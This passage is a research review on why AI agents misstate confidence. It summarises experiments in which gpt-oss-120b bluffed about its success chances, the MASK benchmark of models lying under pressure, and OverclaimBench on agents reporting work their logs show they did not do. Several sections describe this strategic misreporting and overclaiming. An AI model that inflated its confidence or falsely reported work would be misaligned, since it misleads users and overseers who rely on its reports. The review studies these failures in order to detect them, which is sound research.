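Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is right, but the probability it gives the right option is 97% if its top option is right and 1% otherwise.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence was high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. But when Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

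The models seem to have learned to judge how concentrated their answers are, which they can do on any topic, and how well they perform on familiar kinds of questions. Only knowledge of past performance could reveal an error that a model makes every time, and this knowledge didn't carry over to unfamiliar topics. Fine-tuning for help-seeking had a similar weakness, since its benefits didn't always extend to costs outside the training range. These limits on generalization restrict what confidence training can do about consistent wrong answers, which Ding found to be common. Agents with tools can also find such errors by running tests, which can reveal mistakes that the model's activations don't.

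Confidence training can also change how a model works out its answers. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) had two small models attempt each of a set of school maths problems ten times. They then trained each model to state, after its answer, the share of its ten attempts at that problem that had been right. The training graded only the stated confidence, not the reasoning or the answer. Yet after training, Llama 3.2 3B checked its work, with phrases such as "let me double-check", in 20% of its answers, up from less than 1.5%. It checked most often when its stated confidence was low, and its least confident answers were nearly five times as long as the original model's.

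On new problems of the same kind, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.207 to 0.057, its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81, and its accuracy rose from 69% to 71%. On harder maths problems, its accuracy rose from 41% to 57%, while that of the other model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, rose only from 55% to 56.4%.

When Jang and colleagues trained Llama on random confidence labels instead, most of the gain in accuracy on the school problems disappeared and the answers became shorter, so the content of the labels mattered. But the calibration error still fell by roughly half, to about 0.11, probably because random labels pull down an average confidence that was too high. The rise in AUROC is therefore stronger evidence than the fall in calibration error that the model learned to recognize its wrong answers.

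The experiment also doesn't show that low confidence causes the checks, although the paper's title suggests that it does. The model states its confidence after answering, so a long answer full of corrections may lower the confidence it states. Hard problems could also cause both the checks and the low confidence. Researchers could test for causation by steering the model towards low confidence before it starts to reason and counting the checks that follow.

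## Theory of why an agent might misstate its confidence

An agent that knows its chances may still report a different number if it gains from doing so. Suppose an agent is scored for accuracy with the Brier score and also receives a bonus of *b* times the confidence it reports. If it believes it will succeed with probability *p* and reports *r*, its expected payoff is

$$-(r-p)^2 - p(1-p) + br$$

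which is highest when

$$r = p + \frac{b}{2}$$

An agent that believes its chance of success is 0.6 and faces a bonus rate of 0.4 does best by reporting 0.8. An honest agent that wrongly believed its chance was 0.8 would report the same number. If both succeed 60% of the time, an evaluator can't distinguish them from forecasts and results alone.

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses agents that earn something from a report besides its score. With the Brier score and a bonus of this kind, every report exceeds the agent's belief by *b*/2, so a reader who knows the bonus can subtract that amount to recover the belief. This fails at the top of the scale, where a bonus of *b* = 0.4 turns every belief of 0.8 or more into a report of 100%. Subtracting 0.2 would also correct the honest agent, so the two agents can be told apart only when the bonus changes. If *b*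 rises to 0.6, the agent that responds to the bonus reports 0.9, while the honest agent still reports 0.8.

Small inflation of stated confidence is hard to detect. The number of results needed grows with the inverse square of the inflation's size, so detecting a 5-point inflation takes about 16 times as many results as detecting a 20-point one.

### When someone acts on the report

A confident report more often helps an agent by getting someone to act in its favor, such as by accepting its patch, than by earning a reward proportional to the stated confidence. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. Her weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, and so has a reason to overstate the chance of rain.

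The Brier score doesn't guarantee honesty if the forecaster cares about the decision based on his forecast. Suppose the mayor will rent the hall if the forecast is 50% or more, and the forecaster believes the probability is 40%. Saying 50% adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to his expected Brier loss, so even a small favour from the hall's owner makes the lie worthwhile.

Boutilier's remedy is to adjust the forecaster's pay so that his pay and his benefit from the decision together form a proper score. In this example, the mayor could deduct the value of the favour whenever she rents the hall, but she has to know what the favour is worth to him.

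Lovén and Tarkoma show that a decision-maker can instead keep the scoring rule and change the threshold for approval. In their example, a supervisor wants to approve any action with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent on the Brier scale. The agent will exaggerate by up to 30 percentage points to get approval, because that adds at most 0.3² = 0.09 to its expected Brier penalty. If the supervisor approved every report of 40% or more, agents that believed their chance of success was as low as 10% would report 40%. If she sets the threshold at 70%, only agents that believe their chance is at least 40% will report enough to meet it, so she approves exactly the actions she wanted to approve.

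Every agent with a belief between 40% and 70% still misreports it as 70%. This doesn't harm the supervisor, but it would mislead anyone who read the number as a probability. The method also requires knowing how much the agent values approval. If approval were worth more than 0.36, no bar would work, because an agent with a belief slightly below 40% would still gain by claiming 100% to get it.

A cluster of confidence reports exactly at the bar would be weak evidence of strategy. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people write round numbers more often than others, and that models probably pick up such patterns from their training text. A model may say 70% because people often do. A better test would be to move the bar from 70% to 73% and see whether the cluster moves too.

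### When the report itself costs nothing

Many agents receive no score for their stated confidence. Their statements are then what economists call cheap talk, messages that affect payoffs only through what the listener does next. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a sender whose interests differ from the listener's will reveal only a range that contains the truth. The ranges become more informative as their interests converge.

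Suppose an agent's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The user wants to rely on the agent exactly as much as that chance warrants, and the agent wants her to rely on it 10 points more. If she believed exact numbers, the agent would add 10 points to each, so she can't believe them. Wolitzky (2024) derives a formula for this case in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, and it shows that the agent can credibly say only whether its chance is above or below 30%. The user's best response is to treat the agent as 65% likely to succeed if it says "above" and 15% if it says "below". An agent whose chance is exactly 30% would like to be treated as 40%, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no reason to prefer one message. If an agent said "83%", the user would learn only that its chance was above 30%. If the agent wanted 25 or more points of extra reliance, it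 couldn't credibly tell her anything about its chance.

In the extreme case, an agent wants the job however unlikely it is to succeed. If it faces no penalty for a false report, now or later, its stated confidence provides no information about whether to hire it.

Asking such an agent to compare tasks may work better. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants to sell one but doesn't care which, so it can truthfully say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to be used has no reason to lie about which of two tasks it would do better. But Wolitzky doubts that this honesty is robust, because even a slight preference for one good could determine what the seller says.

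Lying may also have drawbacks for the sender, such as the risk of an audit. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) finds that even then, senders almost always exaggerate. Listeners expect this, so they aren't fooled on average, and they would underrate a sender who told the truth. Because the scale has a top, senders with good news give reports near it, and listeners can't tell them apart. If confidence reports work this way, numbers near 100% would be the least informative.

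### The Confidence Game

In these models the sender reports only once, but an agent that overstates its confidence may lose later work. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) adds this concern for reputation. A user can do each task herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay an agent to try, for a fee worth less to her than that effort. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. Before the user decides, the agent learns whether its chance of success is high or low and reports one or the other, truthfully or not.

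The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is. An honest agent always reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. An able agent finds more of the tasks easy. Admitting that a task is hard can therefore make an agent look more honest but less able. Suppose able agents find 70% of tasks easy, the others find 30% easy, and the user thinks the agent is equally likely to be either. If it reports that a task is hard and she believes it, the probability she gives to its being able falls from 50% to 30%.

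The principal must delegate a task to see whether the agent succeeds. An agent that admits a task is hard loses the fee, but it can't be seen to fail.

Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to her, doing it herself takes effort worth 5, and the fee is 1. The agent's chance of success is 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.2 on hard ones. If she thinks the agent will succeed with probability *q*, she should delegate when

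$$10q - 1 > 10 - 5$$

or when *q* is above 0.6. She would therefore like to delegate the easy tasks and keep the hard ones.

Now suppose half of agents are honest, half of tasks are easy, and strategic agents always report high confidence. Out of 100 tasks, 75 come with a high report: 50 easy ones and the 25 hard ones that went to strategic agents. After a high report, the chance of success is

$$\tfrac{50}{75}\times 0.9 + \tfrac{25}{75}\times 0.2 \approx 0.67$$

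This is still above 0.6, so she delegates and bluffing still works. She averages 5.5 per task, compared with 5 if she had no agent and 6.5 if every agent were honest, so bluffing removes two-thirds of her potential gain from delegation. She would stop delegating only if fewer than a quarter of agents were honest.

### Why honesty unravels

Arghal and colleagues analyse a two-round game and look for equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing its behaviour and the user updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule. They prove that full honesty is not an equilibrium in either round.

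In the last round, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect, so it will make a high report on every task if the user believes such reports. In the first round, if all agents were honest, a high report would always mean an easy task, and easy tasks still fail 10% of the time. The user would blame any failure after a high report on bad luck, so a strategic agent could make a high report on a hard task, take the fee and keep its reputation.

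How much it bluffs depends on how a failure would affect her trust. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all agents find about half of tasks easy, so she is unsure only about their honesty, and that she delegates only after a high report. The table applies the theorem of Arghal and colleagues to the numbers above. The middle columns show whether she would delegate again if every strategic agent bluffed.

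| Share of agents that are honest | Trust after a success | Trust after a failure | Bluffing on hard tasks in round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 75% | Yes | Yes | Always |
| 29% to 75% | Yes | No | Always if this fee is worth more than 0.8 of the next one, otherwise sometimes |
| 25% to 29% | No | No | Always if this fee is worth more than the next one, otherwise sometimes |

The 0.8 is the chance that a bluff on a hard task fails. An agent that bluffs is certain to earn this round's fee but loses the next one if the bluff fails. If it admits that the task is hard, it gives up this fee and keeps the next.

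When half of agents are honest, a strategic agent that cares enough about the next fee bluffs on a quarter of hard tasks. If it never bluffed, the user would attribute failures to bad luck, and the agent could then bluff without risking the next fee. An honest agent reports high confidence and then fails on 5% of tasks, while a strategic agent bluffing at this rate does so on 15%. One such failure therefore lowers the user's estimate of the probability that the agent is honest from 50% to 25%, which leaves her indifferent between delegating again and not.

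If 60% of agents are honest, the rate rises to 44%, because a user who trusts agents more is quicker to forgive a failure. The rate doesn't fall if agents care even more about the future. Instead, the user forgives failures more often in equilibrium.

Under-reporting, or calling an easy task hard, can also be an equilibrium, but only if users treat a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents make this difficult because they report high confidence on every easy task. Strategic agents would have to outnumber them and reverse the meaning of the reports by reporting low confidence on all easy tasks and high confidence on some hard ones. If 30% of agents are honest, the others would have to report high confidence on at least 43% of hard tasks. This seems unlikely with a real product, where people take 90% confidence as a better sign than 20%.

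The user in this game is also unusually sophisticated, since she knows how strategic agents behave and discounts their reports correctly. *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (Doula, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) studies the user's side. It argues that an assistant's stated uncertainty affects when people check its answers, and that designers should treat the exchange as a repeated game. In a pilot with 180 people, users could accept a recommendation or pay to verify it. When the researchers gave users feedback on every item and scored their decisions, the users verified more and accepted about half as many wrong recommendations without checking. The assistant followed a fixed rule, so "strategic" here doesn't mean that it misreported anything.

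The biggest question about the Confidence Game is whether language models have the motive it assumes. The fee goes to a company, not to the model, so the theory applies only if the model's training or instructions make it act as though being used were valuable to it. Arghal and colleagues think training on human feedback could unintentionally produce this behavior. But such training could also inflate confidence more simply, without creating that motive.

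### Confidence as a habit from training

One simpler explanation is that tests reward guessing. If a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", even a wild guess is better than abstaining. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, including the coding benchmark SWE-bench. They also asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

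This is a good explanation of why models answer when they should abstain, but a weaker one of why they inflate their confidence. A grader that scores only the answer gives "probably 3 July, but I'm not sure" the same point as "3 July", so something else must discourage models from expressing doubt.

Training on human ratings might lead an agent to misstate its confidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a "reward model" learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down replies that express uncertainty, so models learn to produce text that looks like knowledge.

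Tests of reward models support this. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human ratings also showed a dislike of hedging but no preference for emphasis. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high or low confidence scores to the same replies, and every reward model it tested tended to give higher rewards to the high-confidence versions.

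*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions and still found a bias against hedged answers. On school maths problems, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated flatly in only 0.7% of cases. More worryingly, in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the reward model scored a flat wrong answer above a hedged right one more than half the time. A correction to the reward models made them favour the hedged right answer more often in all 20 combinations.

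Language models' answers fit a bias against hedging better than a bias toward emphasis. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, but only 2.1% were openly assertive. Models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers, compared with 11.1% when right), but the difference was too small to be of much use for spotting errors (AUROC of 0.56). Mazzaccara and colleagues found that a small model sounds certain unless its uncertainty features are active, which also suggests a bias against hedging.

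Most of this evidence concerns wording rather than stated probabilities. It also can't show whether training makes the model's estimate too high or leaves the estimate alone and removes only the words of doubt.

### Where the explanations differ

The two accounts can overlap. Suppose developers trained a model on the payoff at the start of this section because their raters liked both accurate forecasts and high numbers. Training would push the model towards a habit of reporting *p* + *b*/2, which is the best strategy under those training conditions, even if the model never worked out that inflating its confidence raises the payoff.

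Changing the incentives after training can help distinguish a strategic agent from one with a fixed habit of overstating its confidence. A strategic agent should report its belief when nothing depends on the number. It should inflate its report more when approval is worth more to it, and less when a failure would lose it valuable future work. In the Confidence Game, it should also bluff most in the last round and with users who will forgive a failure. An agent with a fixed habit should sound equally sure in all these conditions. Comparing easy and hard tasks would be much less useful, because reports on hard tasks have more room to rise under either account. A mismatch between an agent's reports and its bets wouldn't settle the question either, since a habit of stating high numbers could also produce one.

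In RiskEval, stated confidence hardly moved as the penalty for errors rose, which looks more like habit than strategy. But those penalties were points that existed only in the prompt, so a strategic agent that sought the user's approval and ignored the points would have behaved the same way.

A model that reports higher confidence when a prompt mentions money may not be responding to an incentive. It was trained on many sales pitches and many sober technical reports, and a prompt about fees and customers may lead it to write in the style of a sales pitch, even if reporting high confidence earns it nothing. A good test would keep the story and the wording the same and change only whether reporting higher confidence is rewarded.

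## Experiments that separate wrong beliefs from misreported ones

Experimenters can separate misreported beliefs from wrong ones by telling the agent its true chance of success. If the agent still reports a higher chance, the inflated report can't come from a wrong belief.

### Telling the agent its chances

Arghal and colleagues tried this by having OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b play the agent in their Confidence Game. In each run, the prompt gave the model's chance of success as either 85% or 15%, and the model chose which of the two to report. The payoffs were proportional to those in the earlier worked example, so the user would want to delegate only if the chance of success was above 60%.

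The model reported an 85% chance on 98% of the tasks where that was its real chance, and on 56% of the tasks where its real chance was 15%. These figures come from 3,999 replies in 100 versions of the game, which varied the user's opinion of the agent's honesty and ability, and the weight of the current fee compared with the next one. Estimation error can't explain the false reports, because the model only had to copy a number from its prompt.

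However, the model may have bluffed only because it was following its prompt, and it may have no tendency to bluff elsewhere. The prompt described the model as "STRATEGIC", stated that a strategic agent's report need not match its true chance, and instructed it to maximize its payoff. A useful comparison would keep the same prompt but pay the agent the same fee whatever it reported.

There are signs that the model was working out how to play its role. When the shortest prompt gave the payoffs but didn't explain what the user wanted, the model often assumed that a dishonest agent says the opposite of the truth, so it described easy tasks as hard. Arghal and colleagues excluded those results. With the other five prompts, the model bluffed on between 56% and 86% of hard tasks. The lowest rate, which is the paper's main result, came from a prompt that made the model write down its expected payoffs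 before it chose a report.

The model did respond to the payoffs. Raising the weight on the current fee from 5% to 65%, with nothing else in the prompt changed, increased bluffing from about 50% to 65% of hard tasks. In replies where it expected the two reports to earn different amounts, the model chose the better-paying one 95% of the time.

The model's predictions were too pessimistic, though. In cases where the user would always delegate after a high report, it put the chance at 68% on average. Even where a failed bluff couldn't harm its reputation, it predicted that it would earn less than half of the next fee. This pessimism helps to explain why it bluffed less than in the game's equilibrium. Where the current fee had the highest weight and the equilibrium strategy was to bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72% of them.

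Some of the bluffing may also have been a fixed tendency. At nine of the 25 combinations of beliefs about the agent, the user trusts the agent so little that no report would win the task in equilibrium, yet the model still bluffed on 38% to 53% of hard tasks. It may have misjudged the user again, or it may often have given the higher number regardless of the payoff.

### The same question with and without an incentive

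Real agents have to estimate their own chances, so Arghal and colleagues also gave the model multiple-choice maths questions. It answered each question once when simply asked for an answer and a confidence, and once as part of the game. They used the confidence it gave outside the game as a stand-in for its belief. The table covers 1,088 pairs of replies to 478 questions and compares the two replies in each pair.

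| Measure | Plain question | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Mean confidence in right answers minus mean confidence in wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when stated confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The overconfidence gap doubled, mostly because accuracy fell by 6.1 points, while stated confidence rose by 3.5. If the model's internal estimate of its accuracy also fell, it inflated its reports by more than 3.5 points. If that estimate didn't fall, the drop in accuracy added to its estimation error.

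It isn't clear why accuracy fell. The drop remained when the researchers shortened the game prompt, lifted its limit on reply length or removed the instruction to reason about the user. Adding neutral text to the plain prompt didn't lower accuracy, so the prompt's length alone probably isn't the cause. The game may have distracted the model from the maths, as questions about ambiguity seemed to distract the agents in Matsnev's experiments.

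The model's confidence also became less useful for spotting errors. The figures in the table imply that its average confidence stayed at about 90% for right answers but rose from about 62% to 77% for wrong ones. Part of that rise may come from questions the model got wrong only in the game, since it had probably been confident about many of them. In the game, 56% of its reports were exactly 100%, and 94% were multiples of ten, compared with 10% of its plain reports.

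In 65% of cases where the model's plain confidence was below 60%, it reported at least 60% in the game. This probably overstates the game's effect, because a reply with unusually low confidence tends to be followed by a higher one even if the prompt stays the same. The plain ratings on these questions averaged 30%, so random variation is unlikely to explain the whole change. Asking the plain question twice would show how much it contributed.

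The two prompts also differed in more than the incentive, since the game prompt again described the model as strategic and included a story about users, fees and reputation. Even without the game, the model was overconfident by 9.6 points. This overconfidence could come from a wrong belief or a trained habit of giving high numbers, and comparing the prompts can't separate these explanations.

### How much could a sceptical user recover?

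Arghal and colleagues calculated, without human participants, how the bluffing in their first experiment would affect users. They compared a naive user, who believes every report, with a sophisticated one, who knows how often strategic agents bluff. Their benchmark was how much a user would gain from an honest agent, compared with doing all the work herself.

Bluffing removed 68% of this potential gain for the naive user, leaving her 32 of every 100 points. A sophisticated user, who understands the agent's behaviour, would still suffer 71% of that loss and keep about 52 points.

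Knowing about the bluffing helps a user so little because she can't tell which high reports are for easy tasks and which are for hard ones. Suppose she has 200 tasks, half of them easy, and every agent bluffs at the average rate. She receives high reports on about 98 easy tasks and 56 hard ones. If she delegates all 154, about 92 succeed. That is 60%, the success rate below which delegation isn't worthwhile, so she gains almost nothing from the agent whether she believes the high reports or ignores them.

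The share of the loss that no user could recover rose from 59% to 95% when the share of honest agents rose from 10% to 90%. A user who rightly trusts most agents will usually delegate to one that reports high confidence anyway, so knowing the bluffing rate changes few of her decisions.

If every agent is strategic and fewer than 64% have high ability, the naive user does worse than she would with no agent. But when more than 73% have high ability, a user who knows the bluffing rate but underestimates the agents' ability does worse than the naive user, because she turns down too much good work.

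These estimates depend heavily on the set-up. The model played only the first round of a two-round game. The calculation assumes that every strategic agent bluffs on all hard tasks in the second round, where about two-thirds of the naive user's loss occurs. It also assumes that low-ability agents bluff as often as high-ability ones, although in a smaller test the low-ability agents bluffed 11 percentage points less often. The naive user's loss ranged from 68% to 85% depending on the prompt. The calculation is better evidence that bluffing can destroy information than of how much real users lose.

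### Private and public statements

An agent that inflates its confidence to impress someone should give a lower number in private. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested this with ten models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. Pairs of models debated six policy motions. Each model gave an opening speech before seeing its opponent's, then a rebuttal and a closing speech. After every speech, it placed a bet from 0 to 100 representing its chance of winning and explained the bet in a private note.

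The experiment included 60 debates in each of four conditions. Exactly one side wins each debate, so the debaters' average confidence that they will win should be 50%, whoever the judge is. This was useful because the AI judges often disagreed with one another, and the same judge sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

| Condition | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% |
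|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, private bets | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model, private bets | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies, with the chance of winning given as 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Two copies, public bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Models were overconfident before they had seen any opposing argument, and became more so during the debate. Human college debaters start with similar confidence, averaging 65% in an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite.

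Making the bets public had almost no effect. The average opening bet differed by 0.6 points (p = 0.71), and confidence rose by about 11 points in both conditions. This fits a wrong belief or a trained habit better than an attempt to impress. But the public bets were shown to the opponent, another copy of the same model with no say in who won, so a strategic agent would have had little reason to impress it. Showing the bets to the judge, or to a customer choosing between the two debaters, would be a stronger test.

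Opposite changes in different models could also cancel out in the averages. When bets were public, Gemini 2.0 Flash's opening bets were 9 points lower and GPT-4o mini's were 6 points higher. Each model made only 12 opening bets in each condition, so these differences may be due to chance.

Other conditions gave the models extra information. When the prompt said they had a 50% chance of winning, their average opening bet fell to 50%, but their bets still rose by an average of 7 points during the debate. When the prompt described the opponent as highly skilled, the average opening bet should have fallen, but it was 63.9%, almost the same as in ordinary debates between copies. The models seem to have adopted a probability when the prompt stated one, but adjusted little for information that only implied a lower chance.

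Asking models to consider why their opponent might win reduced the rise in their bets during the debate from 11 points to 3. The instruction didn't just lower every bet, since opening bets were no lower than usual, at 67%, and it didn't change the payoffs. One-sided reasoning may therefore have caused part of the rise, and that part would be estimation error.

### Problems with reading bets and private reasoning

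The bets were a poor measure of belief because of how they paid out. A winner gained the amount it had bet plus its opponent's bet, while a loser lost its own. If a model bets *b*, its opponent bets *o* and the model's chance of winning is *p*, its expected gain is

$$p(b+o) - (1-p)b = (2p-1)b + po$$

To maximize its expected winnings, a model should bet 100 if its chance of success is above 50% and nothing if it is below. At exactly 50%, the size of the bet makes no difference. A model that believes its chance is 55% and bets 80 may be trying to earn more, in which case the bet is not a false statement about its chance.

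Some of the private notes contain this kind of reasoning. One model wrote that its opponent would bet a lot, so it "should bet the maximum amount". That was a mistake, because the opponent's bet doesn't affect which bet is best. Another called the debate "very close" but decided to bet more than 50 to "show how confident I am".

Prasad and Nguyen had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each bet with its note to see how often they disagreed. Among notes that contained a number, 17.6% disagreed with the bet when bets were private and 20.4% when they were public. Each condition had fewer than 200 such notes, so this three-point difference could easily be chance, though the researchers suggest that models adjusted their public bets strategically. When the researchers counted only bets that were higher than the note implied, the difference was even smaller, at 14.8% against 15.7%.

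About half of the notes contained no number, so Gemini had to judge whether phrases like "a slightly better chance" matched the bet. More importantly, a private note may not show how the model chose its bet, because the model can write an explanation that fits whatever number it was going to give. A model's admission in its note that it is bluffing is therefore stronger evidence of misreporting than a note that matches the bet is of honesty.

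Lie detectors can't yet reliably separate wrong beliefs from misreported ones. Testing a detector requires models that believe the opposite of what they say, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that existing test models often didn't meet this condition. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models with hidden beliefs and confirmed those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. A judge that read this reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 82% (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest statements). It did well partly because the researchers' choice of models favoured beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that lied on instruction. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

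### A neutral question followed by pressure

Another approach is to ask a model a neutral question and then see whether it contradicts its answer under pressure. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, did this with 1,500 examples written by people. Each concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test works as follows:

1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to make a false statement, for instance while writing a press release.
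2. In separate conversations, it answers a neutral question about the fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, it also answers two related questions.
3. If its neutral answers agree, they count as its belief. If they don't, the test records that it has no belief.
4. Another model extracts a definite answer from each reply. If the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie.

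A model that gives the same wrong poverty rate with and without pressure has made an error but has not lied. The researchers left out prompts that claimed to offer new evidence, because these might have changed the model's belief.

The models lied in 27% to 63% of cases. Among the ten models listed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate and Grok 2 the highest, while GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). The full automated process agreed with human labels in 86% of 150 test cases, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

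The honesty score is the percentage of cases in which a model didn't lie, so evasive replies and cases where the model had no clear belief count toward it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could therefore score 73 even though no model gave an honest, definite answer in more than 46% of cases. When it had a clear belief and didn't evade the question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied more than a third of the time.

The benchmark's current public ranking, Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, uses 500 unpublished examples. Honesty scores run from about 42 to 96. Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) scored 95.3 with extended reasoning, while DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) scored 44.5. Most of these scores were already on Scale AI's *MASK* page in September 2025, so the ranking mainly describes models that are more than a year old. In 2026, *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reported tests of seven newer models.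 Most followed the earlier trend between training compute and honesty, but two were far more honest than that trend would predict.

These differences make it risky to generalize from gpt-oss-120b, the only model in the Confidence Game experiments. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) also found clear differences between developers' models when one AI system managed another that refused to do a task. For example, Anthropic's models never reported a made-up success. How a developer trains its models seems to matter a great deal.

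### Lying or playing a role?

A model that makes a false statement under pressure may be following an instruction. In most categories of MASK, 15% to 25% of the prompts directly request a position that contradicts the model's belief, and about half do in the disinformation category. In another 27% of the examples, private instructions give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user a false story. A model that writes propaganda on request isn't deceiving the person who asked for it, although it may help that person deceive others.

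The developer xAI changed the scoring in response to this problem. According to the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), xAI's version, MASK-Rectified, doesn't count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. Grok 4.5's dishonesty rate on this version was 0.67%. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that an earlier xAI model, Grok Code Fast 1, had a rate of 71.9%, above the company's own limit of 50%. The two figures come from different models and scoring rules, so they don't show how far honesty improved. Scoring the same replies under both rules would show how much the exemption changes the rate. A reply that a grader would recognize as role-play may still mislead a user who can't see the instructions.

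MASK covers statements of fact, but researchers could use the same design for confidence. Suppose a coding agent gives its fix a 60% chance of working when asked neutrally, and 85% when the prompt adds that the client will leave unless given a firm assurance. If such fixes work 40% of the time, the agent is overconfident by 45 points under pressure. The pressure accounts for 25 of those points, and the other 20 were already present in the neutral answer.

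Those 20 points could come from a wrong belief or a trained habit of overstating confidence. The agent's bets might distinguish the two. Asking the neutral question several times wouldn't, because either one would raise every answer.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions for an agent that starts out overconfident for only one reason, assuming the experimenter changes one thing at a time and keeps the wording as similar as possible. A real agent may be overconfident for all three reasons, and then each change would affect only part of the gap.

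| What changes | Estimation error | Trained habit | Strategic misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff: a confident report earns the agent more | No change | No change | Stated confidence rises |
| Payoff: failing after a confident report loses the agent more future work | No change | No change | Stated confidence falls towards belief |
| Audience: someone who decides whether to use the agent will see the report | No change | No change, unless training linked such audiences with a confident style | Stated confidence rises above the private figure |
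| Audience: the listener already knows the agent's true chance | No change | No change | Stated confidence falls towards belief, because inflating it no longer works |
| Knowledge: the agent learns its true chance | Stated confidence falls to the true chance | Stated confidence stays too high | Stated confidence stays too high only while this benefits the agent |
| Knowledge: the agent sees many similar attempts fail | Stated confidence and bets both become more cautious | Bets become more cautious, but stated confidence may stay high | Bets become more cautious, but stated confidence stays high where this still benefits the agent |

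## Agents' reports of their work compared with the logs

Telling a wrong belief from a misreported one requires finding out what the agent believes. A report of completed work can be easier to check, because the software that runs an agent usually keeps a log of the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the results it received. If an agent reports that it read all 221 files in a project and the log shows that it opened 175, the report is false, regardless of what the agent believed or how good its work was.

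An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own log shows it did not do. If an agent says it ran tests that it didn't run, that one false statement is enough to establish an overclaim, because whether it ran them was already settled and the evidence has usually passed through its context. A single forecast that proves wrong isn't enough to show overconfidence, because forecasts concern things the agent doesn't yet know, so many are needed.

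Overconfidence and false reports of work can occur separately. Suppose an agent opens all 100 files in a security review, reports that it did, and says it is 95% sure it found every flaw. If such reviews find every flaw only half the time, the agent is overconfident, but its account of the work is true. Another agent opens 60 of the files, says it read all 100, and gives itself a 50% chance of having found every flaw. If it succeeds half the time, it is well calibrated and would get a better calibration score than the first agent, even though its account of the work is false.

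### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents overclaim when nothing prevents them from doing the work. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks. In each one, the agent reviews files in which the researchers have planted defects, then writes a one-page brief.

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
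|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the security of a cloud infrastructure set-up | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Check mathematical proofs before sign-off | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next two weeks of work | 519 | 3 |

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times. Eight commercial models used their developers' own coding tools, and four open-weight models used Anthropic's tool, Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. Each commercial model's context window (the amount of text it can work with at once) was large enough to hold all the files for any task. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews and did not pressure them to lie.

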